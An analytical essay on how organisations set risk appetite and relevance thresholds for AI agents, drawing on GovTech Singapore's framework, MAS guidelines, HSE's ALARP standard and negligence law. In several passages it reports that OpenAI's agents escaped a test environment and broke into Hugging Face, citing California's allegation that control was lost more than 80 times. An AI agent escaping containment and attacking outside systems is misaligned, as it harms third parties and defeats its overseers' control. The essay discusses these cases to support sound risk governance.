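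Stating a risk appetite in stronger words doesn't set a threshold. A hospital may be averse to leaks of patient data, but it can't reduce the chance of a leak to zero if its agent reads patient records. It can either withhold the records or accept some small chance of a leak. If it accepts that chance, the word "averse" doesn't specify how large a chance is acceptable.

### From a statement to a grid

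The board of the retailer that could lose at most $5 million and still function should first split its risk appetite by kind of harm, because a single level would be too strict for some harms and too loose for others. It can state its limit for the company's own losses in dollars, for exposed data in number of people, and for interrupted service in hours. Suppose the board decides that no single kind of agent failure may have more than a 5% chance per year of costing the company over $1 million.

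The governance team next scales the impact bands to the company's capacity. GovTech Singapore's dollar bands happen to suit this retailer, with level 3 starting at 0.2% of its capacity, level 4 at 2% and level 5 at 20%. With the same proportions, a startup that could lose at most $200,000 would start these levels at $400, $4,000 and $40,000. If it copied GovTech's dollar figures instead, a $200,000 loss would wipe it out but score only level 4.

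The impact score should cover the total loss from one kind of failure over a year. Otherwise it understates small, repeated losses, such as the 40 mistaken $60 refunds a day that cost $876,000 a year. Using the yearly total, those refunds score 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood.

The team then assigns yearly probabilities to the likelihood bands, based on the volume of work it expects. One boundary should fall on the board's limit, so the retailer ends level 2 at 5%. If level 2 ran from 1% to 10%, a 2% chance and a 9% chance of losing more than $1 million would get the same score, although only the 2% chance is within the limit. The retailer's other boundaries (1%, 20% and 50%) are illustrative.

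The team can now mark the intolerable cells. The board's limit applies only to the top row, where a likelihood of 3 or more exceeds it. The board has to decide separately on level 4, which covers losses from $100,000 to $1 million. One approach is to keep the expected loss constant. A 5% chance of losing $1 million and a 50% chance of losing $100,000 both have an expected loss of $50,000, so the equivalent limit for level 4 lies between 5% and 50%, depending on the size of the loss. Suppose the board picks 20%. At level 3, the expected loss can exceed $50,000 only if a loss in the upper half of the band is more likely than not, so the team marks only the last cell in that row for attention.

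| | Likelihood 1: below 1% | Likelihood 2: 1–5% | Likelihood 3: 5–20% | Likelihood 4: 20–50% | Likelihood 5: above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact 5: above $1 million | leave | act | over limit | over limit | over limit |
| Impact 4: $100,000 to $1 million | leave | leave | act | over limit | over limit |
| Impact 3: $10,000 to $100,000 | leave | leave | leave | leave | act |
| Impact 1 or 2: below $10,000 | leave | leave | leave | leave | leave |

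The retailer has to reduce any risk over the limit or stop using the agent in the way that creates it. In the top two rows, a risk marked "act" is within the limit if its score is right. But scorers often differ by one level, so the retailer also treats the cell next to the limit as relevant. It scores each risk without its controls to decide whether the risk is relevant, then scores it again with the controls to check that the remaining risk is within the limit.

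The eight relevant cells don't form a rectangle, so no pair of minimum scores could select exactly those cells. The moderate stance, at least 3 on both scales, would include (3, 3) and (3, 4), which this retailer can leave alone, and exclude (5, 2), which it wants to examine.

The board's limit applies equally to a loss of $1.1 million and one of $6 million, although only the second exceeds the company's capacity of $5 million. The board needs a much lower limit for losses above that capacity, say 0.1% a year. A likelihood score of 1 means only that the chance is below 1%, which isn't enough to establish that a risk meets this limit. Any failure that could cost more than $5 million should therefore count as relevant, whatever its likelihood score. This override is based on the company's capacity and covers only losses that could ruin it.

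The other gap is that the 5% limit applies to each risk separately. Two independent risks at 4% each are within the limit but together give a 7.8% chance of at least one such loss, so a company that wants an overall limit would have to divide it among its risks.

The last step is approval by the body accountable for the risk appetite. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association of about 150 financial firms in Asia, argued in a reply to Singapore's financial regulator that boards should set the strategy and the appetite framework, and leave detailed implementation to committees and senior management. This division is sensible for scoring individual agents, but the board should approve the grid because it determines how much risk the company takes.

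Directors can check the threshold without studying all 25 cells if the governance team turns some of the cells it proposes to leave alone into plain sentences, such as "we will take no special action on a 4% chance of losing $900,000 this year". If a director objects to one of these sentences, the team has found a problem with the threshold before anyone has scored an agent.

### Borrowing the limits that people already have

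An organisation may already have usable numbers in the limits it places on its staff. Ravi Menon used to head the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator. *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* (Tan, 2026) reports that he asked why anyone would give an AI agent looser limits than an experienced portfolio manager. If a firm lets its managers trade up to a certain amount without approval, it has already expressed a risk appetite in dollars and can use that amount as an upper bound for an agent.

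GovTech Singapore gives examples of such limits in its advice on adapting controls. In one company, a manager must approve any transaction above $1,000 and any change that affects more than 100 records, and a director must approve transactions above $10,000. In a financial firm, two people approve every transaction, and those above $50,000 also need confirmation by text message. The financial firm in effect has no appetite for unsupervised payments, and it can enforce that limit, though it could not enforce a zero chance of error.

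But the same limit per transaction allows much larger losses from an agent than from a person, because the agent can act far more often. Under the first company's rule, an agent could wrongly pay out $900 without anyone's approval. If the retailer adopted that rule, 223 such payments would use up the $200,000 a year that it is willing to lose through its customer-service agents. An agent could make that many payments in an afternoon, while a person might take weeks. The Financial Stability Board warned in June 2026 that the risks of autonomous AI in finance can "materialise at great speed", according to The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

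An agent therefore needs a cap on its total payments per hour or day as well as a limit on each one. The cap should count all payments, since the company may not discover which ones were mistakes until much later.

### Comparing a control's cost with the loss it prevents

A limit doesn't tell a company whether to reduce a risk that is already within it. For that, the company can compare the cost of a control with the loss it prevents. Suppose a control costs $30,000 a year and removes three quarters of the chance of a $400,000 loss. If the yearly chance is p, the control prevents an expected loss of 0.75 × p × $400,000, or $300,000 × p. It therefore pays for itself when p is above 10%. In general, the threshold is

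p = c ÷ (w × r × L)

Here c is the yearly cost of the control, L is the loss, r is the fraction by which the control reduces the chance of that loss, and w is the weight the organisation gives to a dollar of loss compared with a dollar of cost. An organisation that counts losses double has a w of 2, and its threshold falls to 5%.

In this method, w expresses the organisation's risk appetite. Logarithmic utility, which economists often use to model risk aversion, gives a rough check on whether a value of w is reasonable. It treats each dollar lost as mattering more when less money remains, so a loss of a tenth of a company's capacity counts for about 1.05 times its dollar amount, a loss of half for 1.39 times, and a loss of four fifths for twice. A weight of 2 for a $400,000 loss would therefore suit a company with a capacity of about $500,000. With the retailer's capacity of $5 million, the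 weight would be only 1.04, though the retailer might use a higher one if the $400,000 leaves out costs such as lost customers.

The threshold varies widely within a single impact level. With w at 1, the same control pays for a $100,000 loss, at the bottom of level 4, only if the chance of that loss is above 40%. For a loss of almost $1 million, at the top, it pays if the chance is above about 4%. The control's price matters just as much. For the $400,000 loss, an equally effective control that cost $3,000 would pay if the chance were above 1%, so a cheap safeguard may be worth having for risks that would be dropped under a grid.

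This method is awkward as a relevance criterion, though, because a team has to know which control it would use before it can decide whether the risk warrants one. The team also has to estimate how much the control would help, which is hard to measure for rare failures.

Evaluating each pair of risk and control separately can also give the wrong answer because, as Khoo and colleagues point out, some controls address several risks. Suppose the $30,000 control removes three quarters of the chance of three separate $400,000 losses, each with a 4% chance. None of the three risks reaches the 10% threshold alone, but across all three the control prevents an expected loss of $36,000 a year, which is more than it costs. Separate evaluation can also favor too many controls when two address the same risk. If the first reduces the chance of a loss from 12% to 3%, a second control with the same price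 and effectiveness is no longer worth buying.

Most seriously, the cost test ignores how large a loss the organisation can bear. At an 8% chance, the control prevents an expected loss of only $24,000, so it fails the test when w is 1. But a company that could not survive the $400,000 loss should not accept an 8% chance of it every year. The test also leaves out losses to other people unless someone adds them. The organisation should therefore use the grid to decide which risks it must reduce, and can use the cost test to decide which of the others are worth reducing.

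### Defaults by sector

For organisations that have not derived their own threshold, GovTech Singapore links its three illustrative stances to sectors: conservative for health care, finance, law and government; moderate for e-commerce, online software and professional services; and aggressive for internal tools and early-stage startups.

Defaults like these are useful because they give a team a starting point to correct, and because a system's sector partly indicates how serious its failures tend to be. GovTech Singapore justifies the conservative stance by citing patient safety, financial integrity and regulatory compliance.

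But the categories overlap. A law firm provides professional services, and an early-stage startup may sell medical software. Hospitals and banks have internal tools too, so "internal tools" isn't a sector. A bank with an internal agent could choose either the conservative or the aggressive stance, and its choice would determine whether it has to act on risks scored (4, 1), (4, 2), (3, 3), (3, 4) and (3, 5).

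The defaults can also count the same fact twice. GovTech Singapore tells health-care organisations to elevate all risks that involve patient safety or medical information when they put the register into context, and these risks then face a stricter threshold as well. For internal tools, the double counting makes the rule more lenient. Vibe Coder's deletion of data scores only 3 for impact because the app is a test that never reaches production. For the same reason, the aggressive stance would apply and require an impact of 4, so it would drop the risk.

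GovTech Singapore justifies the aggressive stance partly on the premise that incidents on internal systems are acceptable. This is reasonable for an agent that tidies up meeting notes, but not for one that runs the payroll or holds administrator passwords. An agent used only internally can also reach external systems, as when models taking part in an internal test broke into Hugging Face. The aggressive stance still flags every risk with an impact of 5, but this protects the organisation only if scorers consider damage beyond the internal system when they judge impact.

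Even ASIFMA, whose members would benefit from lighter rules for internal tools, argues that whether a tool is internal or client-facing should inform a risk assessment but not automatically determine it. Yet in the same reply it asks for IT helpdesk bots to be treated as lower-risk, with minimal obligations, even though a helpdesk agent that can reset passwords could give an attacker control of an employee's account.

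The aggressive default for startups is based on their willingness to take risks, which can exceed their ability to bear them. Founders may be happy to gamble, but a startup with $300,000 in the bank would barely survive a $250,000 loss. On the unadjusted dollar bands, this loss scores 4 for impact, and the aggressive stance does not flag it if its likelihood is 2. If the startup scales the bands to the losses it can bear, the impact score rises to 5 and the same stance flags the loss at that likelihood. Startups can therefore use an aggressive stance more safely once they rescale the impact bands.

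### One threshold or several

The thresholds in Khoo and colleagues' two worked examples differ only in minimum likelihood, which is 4 for the research agent and 3 for Vibe Coder. The lower threshold makes sense if Vibe Coder belongs to a different, more conservative company. But Khoo and colleagues also call Vibe Coder's larger number of controls sensible because a coding agent that can run code and change system resources is riskier, and that added risk is not a good reason for a lower threshold.

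If one company owned both agents and used both thresholds, it would have to act on a risk scored (3, 3) in Vibe Coder but could ignore one with the same score in the research agent. Yet both scores are supposed to represent about the same loss and the same chance. A riskier agent doesn't need a lower threshold to get more attention, because more of the register applies to it (48 risks against 38 here) and its risks should get higher scores.

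Varying the threshold by kind of harm makes more sense. The retailer might act on any risk with a 1% yearly chance of exposing a thousand customers' records, but accept a higher chance of losing $1 million of its own money. Each limit would apply to all of its agents, so the retailer would still treat identical risks the same way.

Some exceptions are also reasonable. A subsidiary that has to survive on its own money has its own risk capacity, so it needs its own impact bands. Scores for an agent with no track record are less reliable, so the organisation might flag the agent's risks at one likelihood level lower than usual for the first few months. Differences in the cost of controls don't justify an exception, because they belong in the cost test. Nor do differences in an agent's usefulness, which belong in the decision whether to deploy it.

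Each additional threshold also gives a project team another chance to argue that its agent belongs under the most lenient one. The body that approves the main grid should therefore approve the exceptions too, preferably before the team has scored the agent.

### What supervisors ask for

Standard-setters and regulators mostly let each organisation set its own thresholds. NIST, the American standards institute, designed its AI Risk Management Framework to help organisations prioritise risks, but the framework does not prescribe a risk tolerance, on the grounds that the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on context and use.

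MAS issued its *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, which cover AI agents, on 7 October 2026. The guidelines make a financial institution's board and senior management responsible for effective oversight of AI risks, including setting a clear risk appetite (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). Firms may tailor their approach to their own risk profile (Xinhua, 2026, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*). The expectations for oversight and risk management systems apply from October 2027, and those for controls over an AI system's life cycle apply from October 2028 (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*).

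A firm links its risk appetite to individual uses of AI by assessing materiality, meaning how much each use matters to the firm's risk. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management* summarises the November 2025 proposal for the guidelines, under which a firm would assess at least three dimensions: impact, complexity and reliance. Waystone's *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) explains impact as the effect on customers, operations and compliance, and complexity as matters such as an opaque model or data problems. Reliance is how far the firm depends on the AI, for example for a final decision. More material uses need stronger controls and testing. Waystone also reads the proposal as requiring firms to add "AI risk appetite and thresholds" to their existing frameworks.

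Materiality applies to a whole use of AI, while a relevance criterion applies to a single risk, so a bank could need both. It would first decide how closely to examine its fraud-detection agent, then which of that agent's risks to act on. The two decisions should use the same impact bands. Otherwise, the bank could classify an agent as immaterial and never score a failure that its grid would have put over the limit.

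The November proposal improves on the ARC Framework's worked examples because firms would assess materiality both before and after controls, so a safeguard could not hide a risk. Baker McKenzie also describes a requirement for clear controls over retiring AI that exceeds the firm's risk tolerance, which would give the tolerance a practical effect after deployment.

In its objections to the proposal, ASIFMA argued that complexity is an unreliable measure of risk and will date quickly, and that a materiality assessment should depend on how a firm uses the AI and what a failure would do. This is largely right about impact, since an opaque model that summarises research papers may do little harm. But complexity can make failures more likely and harder to predict, which is why IMDA counts it as a likelihood factor for agents. A firm could reasonably use complexity to adjust a likelihood score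 or widen a safety margin, without treating a harmless use as material because the system is complex.

ASIFMA also asked MAS to clarify when a business process is "materially dependent" on AI, but warned against definitions or thresholds that would stop firms from judging this for themselves. Firms want to know what will satisfy the supervisor, but a number that settled this would also replace some of their own risk appetite with the supervisor's. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance firms need for agents.

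## Limits that law and harm to others place on the organisation's choice

Supervisors mostly let an organisation choose its own risk appetite, but its agents can harm people who had no say in the choice. When the retailer's board accepts a 5% chance per year of losing over $1 million, it risks the company's money in return for cheaper customer service. If the retailer's agent gives a customer's address to a violent former partner, the harm falls on the customer, while the retailer still keeps the savings.

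Risk appetite describes the risk an organisation takes for its own gain. But an agent's errors can harm customers, bystanders and other firms, who haven't agreed to the risk and don't share the gain. The organisation's willingness to take a risk therefore isn't enough to make it acceptable, so appetite can't be the only input to the risk criteria.

Errors can harm parties outside the organisation. During a hacking test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

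An organisation may consider harm to others as well as its own gain when it decides how much risk to accept. A hospital exists to treat patients, for example, so its board may already give their injuries great weight. But that depends on the board's goodwill, and patients can't check how much weight the board gives their injuries. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) avoids this problem by defining risk tolerance as the total risk from AI that society, not the developer, is willing to accept. It notes, however, that developers currently set this level themselves, implicitly, through the safeguards they choose.

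The people an agent affects differ in whether they have consented and whether they share in the gains. A customer may have accepted the terms of service and may pay lower prices because of the agent, while a bystander has done neither. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes a polluting factory whose economic benefits to Sweden outweigh the total health risks. The neighbours bear all of those risks but get a much smaller share of the benefits. A calculation that only adds up costs and benefits ignores how they are distributed.

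A standard that the organisation doesn't control should limit its choice, but the organisation shouldn't need permission from everyone it exposes to risk. As Hansson points out, a strict right not to be exposed to any risk would forbid driving through a town where other people live, and requiring actual consent would let everybody veto everybody else.

A tiny risk to each person can still produce victims if enough people bear it. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from an aeroplane. Ten million people in Jeb's position each face a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury over a lifetime, so about ten of them will suffer it. Endörfer calls a harm foreseeable when the expected number of victims is roughly one or more. If an agent serves two million customers and each has a 1 in 100,000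 chance of serious harm, the organisation should expect 20 victims.

### Contracts, insurance, liability and public benefit

A contract can provide consent to the risks an agent poses to others. A business customer that negotiates limits on what a supplier's agent may do has meaningfully accepted the remaining risk. Someone who clicks through terms to reach their own bank account has consented in a much weaker sense. A person whose address the agent publishes may never have dealt with the company, and so may not have consented at all.

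Insurance can compensate injured people when the organisation can't afford to, but it doesn't make the agent safer. It may also give the organisation less reason to be careful, unless the insurer raises the premium when the agent performs badly.

If courts made a company pay for all the harm its agents cause, its appetite for its own losses would already account for other people's losses. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains the two main liability rules. Under strict liability, the defendant is liable however careful it was. Under negligence, the victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. Victims of a careful company therefore bear their own losses under a negligence rule.

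Even strict liability makes a company pay for only part of the harm its agents cause. Some victims never learn that an agent was involved, and others can't afford to sue. If an agent causes outsiders an average of $1 million of harm a year, but only 30% of it leads to a successful claim, the company pays an average of $300,000 a year. A startup with only $200,000 in assets can't pay more than that, however much it owes, so liability protects outsiders least when the harm is large compared with the company's assets.

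*Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers holding agents built for a specific field, such as medicine, to a higher liability standard than general-purpose ones. It warns that this could drive well-resourced developers out of those fields and leave the work to companies that build less safe agents.

The public may also benefit from a risky agent. An agent that sorts emergency calls faster could save more people than its mistakes kill. That is a good reason to allow the agent, but it doesn't justify leaving the people it harms with nothing. The philosopher Rahul Kumar, whose view Endörfer discusses, would permit air travel provided that airlines meet standards of due care and anyone hurt has a claim to compensation. Endörfer adds that the compensation should match the injury. A theory that judges the risk only in advance might justify only a sum discounted by the probability of injury, which for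 Jeb would be almost nothing.

### The British tolerability standard

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, has a detailed standard for risks that an organisation imposes on others. The standard began with nuclear power. After the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, Frank Layfield recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and argued that the evaluation of risk should be based on public opinion.

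HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) applies the approach to hazards in general and divides risks into three regions. For the risk of death, it suggests these boundaries:

| Region | One person's risk of death per year | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons |
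| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable, and review it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

The limit for the public is ten times stricter than the one for workers. It applies to people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society", so public benefit can justify some risk, but not every level of it. HSE also suggests that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its probability is higher than 1 in 5,000 per year.

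HSE explains that a rule which only balances costs against benefits sets no upper limit on risk. A limit on each person's risk also stops an organisation from concentrating danger on one individual on the grounds that the total risk is small. Hansson imagines a gas leak at a factory. Sending in the only qualified repairman carries a 90% chance of killing him, while venting the gas gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Sending him in would result in fewer expected deaths (0.9 rather than 10), but Hansson argues that a rational person could refuse to send him because doing so would be unfair to him.

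HSE acknowledges that the numerical limits rarely constrain an organisation's choice. Even in construction, the risk of death in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers. The limits cover only deaths, and HSE describes them as guidelines. Organisations are constrained mostly by the duty that applies in the middle region, to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

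That phrase gets its meaning from a 1949 case about a mine, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that an organisation must adopt a safety measure unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A measure can therefore be compulsory even if it costs more than its benefit is worth. Spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 would not.

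HSE gives no formula for "gross". Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical sites and since withdrawn, assumed that the permitted ratio of cost to benefit should start at 1 and rise with the risk. It mentioned a suggested maximum of 10.

Researchers have started to apply the ALARP principle to AI. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) uses it for complex models, including neural networks, in safety-critical work. Its definition requires risk to be reduced until further reduction would be "disproportionate to benefits gained", which is a weaker duty than the usual test of "gross" disproportion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) suggests that ALARP eases the problem that the severity of catastrophic AI risks can seem infinite. It may not, because if the loss were infinite, no finite cost could be disproportionate to reducing its probability. The developer would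 therefore also need an upper limit on the risk.

ALARP, the British standard that risks be as low as reasonably practicable, can require a company to work on a risk that a relevance rule would drop. Suppose a gas company's agent sorts reports of leaks in a town of 100,000 people, and its mistakes give each resident a 1 in 200,000 chance of death per year. That is a twentieth of HSE's limit for the public but five times the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. A developer thinking about one resident might score the risk 5 for impact and 1 for likelihood, and GovTech Singapore's moderate stance would drop it. Across the whole town, though, the chance of at least one death in a year is about 39% if the deaths are independent. Under ALARP, the company has to look for reasonably practicable ways to reduce the risk.

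HSE's principles for judging ALARP exclude a company's ability to afford a measure from the assessment. The retailer scaled its impact bands to its own capacity, which is sensible for its own losses, but a broken leg is equally serious whether a rich or a poor company's agent causes it. The bands for harm to others should therefore be the same for a startup and a bank.

Because a workplace has so many hazards, HSE has its own relevance criterion and expects organisations to consider only hazards that are a "reasonably foreseeable cause of harm". Whether a foreseeable but unlikely event counts depends on its consequences, which is much like an override for severe impact.

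### The American negligence formula

American courts have a different way to judge whether someone took reasonable care. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies it to AI agents. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, a defendant breaches its duty if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of adequate precautions, P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. For an agent, B might be the cost of a content filter or of human approval. Few precautions remove a whole risk, so P × L should cover only the part of the expected loss that the precaution would prevent.

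The negligence formula gives the same cost-based threshold that an organisation might use for its own losses, but with everyone else's losses added. Suppose a $30,000 control removes three quarters of the chance of an accident that would cost the company $100,000 and cause $900,000 of injuries to outsiders, which the company won't have to pay for. If the company counts only its own loss, the control is worth buying when the yearly chance of an accident is above 40%. The negligence formula includes the full $1 million, so the threshold falls to 4%. Under the British duty, at the suggested maximum cost-to-benefit ratio of 10, it falls to 0.4%.

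Leaving out a cheap precaution could be negligent even for a risk that is dropped under the grid, so a team should check for such precautions before it drops any risk to people outside the organisation.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes this reading of negligence as debated, so lawyers may disagree about how much weight the formula deserves. It also predicts that industry standards for risk analysis and outside audits will become a baseline for developers. Following common practice is not a complete defence, though. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of reasonable care, although tugboats commonly lacked one. HSE likewise warns that a universal practice in an industry may not be good practice.

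*Operational Agency* notes that an AI system's internal risk assessments could give a court the probabilities and losses the formula needs. An organisation's risk register could presumably do the same. An entry that reads "impact 5, likelihood 2, not relevant" shows that the company foresaw the harm and chose to do nothing specific about it. Keeping no register would be a poor response, since a court can ask what a reasonable company would have foreseen. It is better to record why the company left the risk alone, including which precautions it considered and what they would have cost.

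### Legal floors

Some legal duties apply however an organisation scores its risks. The EU AI Act imposes extra duties for uses it classes as high-risk, including recruitment and credit scoring. An agent that screens job applicants can fall under these duties even if the organisation scores every risk as low.

The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Most of the Act's other rules have applied since 2 August 2026, and its original prohibitions since February 2025.

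Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that, despite the delay, all eight Annex III categories keep their requirements for risk management, data governance and human oversight. In *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026), Mills adds that a company that repurposes someone else's AI system for a high-risk use takes on the duties of a provider. This could easily happen with a general-purpose agent. If a manager asks an AI office assistant to rank job applicants, the use may become high-risk without any change to the software.

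Data protection and sector rules set other minimum requirements. GovTech Singapore gives examples of how to add them to a risk register. A Singapore hospital would rewrite "exposing personal information" as exposing patient records, and note the possible criminal liability and the duty to notify the data protection regulator within three days. An American securities firm would rewrite "unauthorised transactions" as a breach of customer-protection rules that requires an immediate report to the industry's regulator.

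In the ARC Framework, though, these duties mainly affect the impact score. A severe regulatory violation scores 5 for impact, but if the team gives it a likelihood of 2, they still drop it under the moderate stance. The hospital would then have no specific control for a leak that it must report within three days. Legal duties should be a separate condition in the rule, so that a low likelihood score can't override them.

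### California's suit and what counts as foreseeable

Foreseeability matters in all of these standards, but it is hard to apply to agents because they choose their own steps. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that a developer's negligence may therefore be hard to prove. California takes the opposite view of the Hugging Face attack in its suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. On this view, it was enough to foresee that capable hacking agents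 might get out of a weak test environment and attack somebody, even without predicting that they would choose Hugging Face.

Whether an accident is foreseeable almost always depends on how precisely it is described, since more detail makes it harder to foresee. A risk register entry such as "the agent uses its network access to enter another organisation's systems" seems to have the right level of detail, because it is specific enough to suggest controls without naming the victim.

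The complaint also cites OpenAI's nearly decade-long record of warning about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence against it. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The reply may help OpenAI argue that the suit is unfair, but it weakens any argument that OpenAI could not have foreseen the problem, since it includes OpenAI among the labs that identified it.

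The suit is a limited guide because its claims are still allegations, and some of the harm may seem foreseeable only in hindsight. California sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so the court may never apply the negligence formula. Florida pleaded negligence and strict liability in a separate suit in June, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), but that case concerns the safety of ChatGPT.

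California wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the practices the state calls risky. A company that has budgeted for damages may not have budgeted for losing the profits that made the risk attractive. The California Attorney General also makes a version of the third-party argument, that people and businesses that use the internet shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

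### Writing a floor into the rule

An organisation can keep the grid it derived from its appetite and add conditions that the grid can't override. For example, it could treat a risk as relevant, whatever its scores, if any of these is true:

- A law, licence or regulator requires the organisation to guard against it.
- There is an identifiable way for it to kill or irreversibly injure someone outside the organisation.
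- At next year's expected volume, it will probably cause serious harm to at least one outsider, even if the harm is reversible.

The condition on irreversible injury deliberately leaves out likelihood, because likelihood scores for such rare failures are mostly judgement. It applies only if there is an "identifiable way" for the injury to happen, meaning that the team can describe the steps from the agent's action to the injury. Without this requirement, the condition would cover every disaster that somebody can imagine. Someone outside the project should check whether such steps exist, because the developers have less work to do if they find none.

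The organisation also has to define "irreversible injury". Death and permanent disability are clear cases, and publishing a secret address or a medical record should probably count too. Suppose a startup with GovTech Singapore's aggressive stance scores the publication of an address (4, 2). The risk would be excluded under the grid but still relevant under the floor if publication counts as irreversible injury.

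The condition on probable harm covers losses that are small for the organisation but serious for the victim, such as the $2,000 that a customer needed for rent. The condition works best with a separate impact score for harm to others.

*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a standard of care for developers and considers whether an agent's approval gates also trigger at legally important moments. Its examples form a useful checklist for finding such risks: large financial commitments, irreversible changes to live systems, harm to third parties and the publication of factual claims. A team can go through the agent's tools and mark each one that could reach such a moment without a person's approval.

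A risk that meets one of these conditions doesn't automatically rule out the agent, but the team has to look for controls, adopt those whose cost isn't grossly disproportionate, and record why it rejected the others. The organisation should also set an upper limit on the risk of death that remains after controls, well below HSE's 1 in 10,000 for the public. The board can make the floor stricter when its risk appetite falls, but it shouldn't lower the floor when its appetite rises, and no project team should be able to waive it.

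## Risks below the threshold and how they add up

Most risks usually fall below the relevance threshold, even when the criterion includes a floor for legal duties and harm to outsiders. In GovTech Singapore's fact-checking example, 29 of the 35 risks fall below it. An organisation can drop these risks, record that it accepts them, rely on the baseline controls that every agent has, or monitor them.

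Dropping a risk takes no effort, and GovTech Singapore more or less tells developers to do it when it asks them to keep only the relevant risks for consideration. But a year later, nobody can tell whether the team judged the risk harmless or forgot about it.

In an Australian government pilot, an officer completing the Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment* explains each risk rating in up to about 200 words, including the controls and assumptions behind it. If all the risks are low, the officer may recommend that an executive sponsor accept them. A medium or higher rating normally leads to a full assessment or to changes that bring the rating down. The written explanation is the most useful part because it lets later readers see which facts the acceptance depends on.

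Baseline controls, such as logging, suit small risks that are too numerous to treat one by one. Monitoring suits risks that give some warning before they do much harm. IMDA suggests alerts for events such as repeated tool calls within a short time, which could show that an agent is starting to overload a database. An alert is much less useful for a leaked home address, because the harm is done by the time anyone reads the alert.

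### Mandatory controls that the filter can remove

The ARC Framework's risk threshold can remove much of its apparent baseline of controls. Khoo and colleagues state that cardinal controls "must be adopted as is", but their register attaches every control to a risk, and only risks above the threshold require explicit mitigation.

When the filter drops a low-scoring risk, it removes controls that the low score doesn't rely on as well as those it does. It drops the risk of a compromised language model because the research agent uses trusted providers. But the same register entry contains another cardinal control, a binding agreement that the provider won't log the organisation's data or train on it. That agreement is still needed with a trusted provider, yet the filter removes the requirement along with the risk. It removes the regular review of logs, also a cardinal control, in the same way.

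GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* describes baseline risks as applying to all agentic systems, and Khoo and colleagues write that the framework guarantees a minimum level of safety and security. But the fact-checking team applies the same threshold to the baseline risks as to the other risks, and 15 of the 17 baseline risks fall below it.

On one reading, cardinal controls are mandatory only for relevant risks, so the framework guarantees no minimum set of controls. If they are mandatory for every system, the filter saves much less work, because about half of the register's 88 controls are cardinal, though many concern capabilities that a given agent lacks. A governance team could choose a short list of low-effort controls, such as logging, separate credentials and data agreements with providers, and require them wherever they apply, regardless of risk scores. A team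 that leaves one out would have to explain why, in keeping with GovTech Singapore's comply-or-explain approach.

### Four hundred small risks

Risk appetite covers the whole organisation, but a relevance criterion applies to one risk in one system. Suppose the retailer runs 40 agentic systems, each with 10 severe risks that have just under a 1% chance of occurring per year. All 400 risks fall below the threshold in the retailer's grid. If they are independent, the formula for repeated actions puts the chance of at least one severe event in a year at about 1 − 0.99^400, or 98%. The retailer should expect about four a year. If each costs a little over $1 million, five would exceed its capacity of $5 million, and the chance of five or more in a year is about 37%.

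To keep the total chance at 5%, each risk would have to satisfy

p = 1 − 0.95^(1/400) ≈ 0.013% a year,

or about 1 in 7,800. A five-point scale can't show this. In the retailer's grid, a risk at 0.9% and one at 0.01% both score 1. Adding more levels wouldn't help much, because nobody could tell which one a risk belongs in. By the 3/n rule for failures that have not yet occurred, showing that a risk is below 0.013% would take about 23,000 years of operation without a failure, or nearly 600 years with 40 identical agents.

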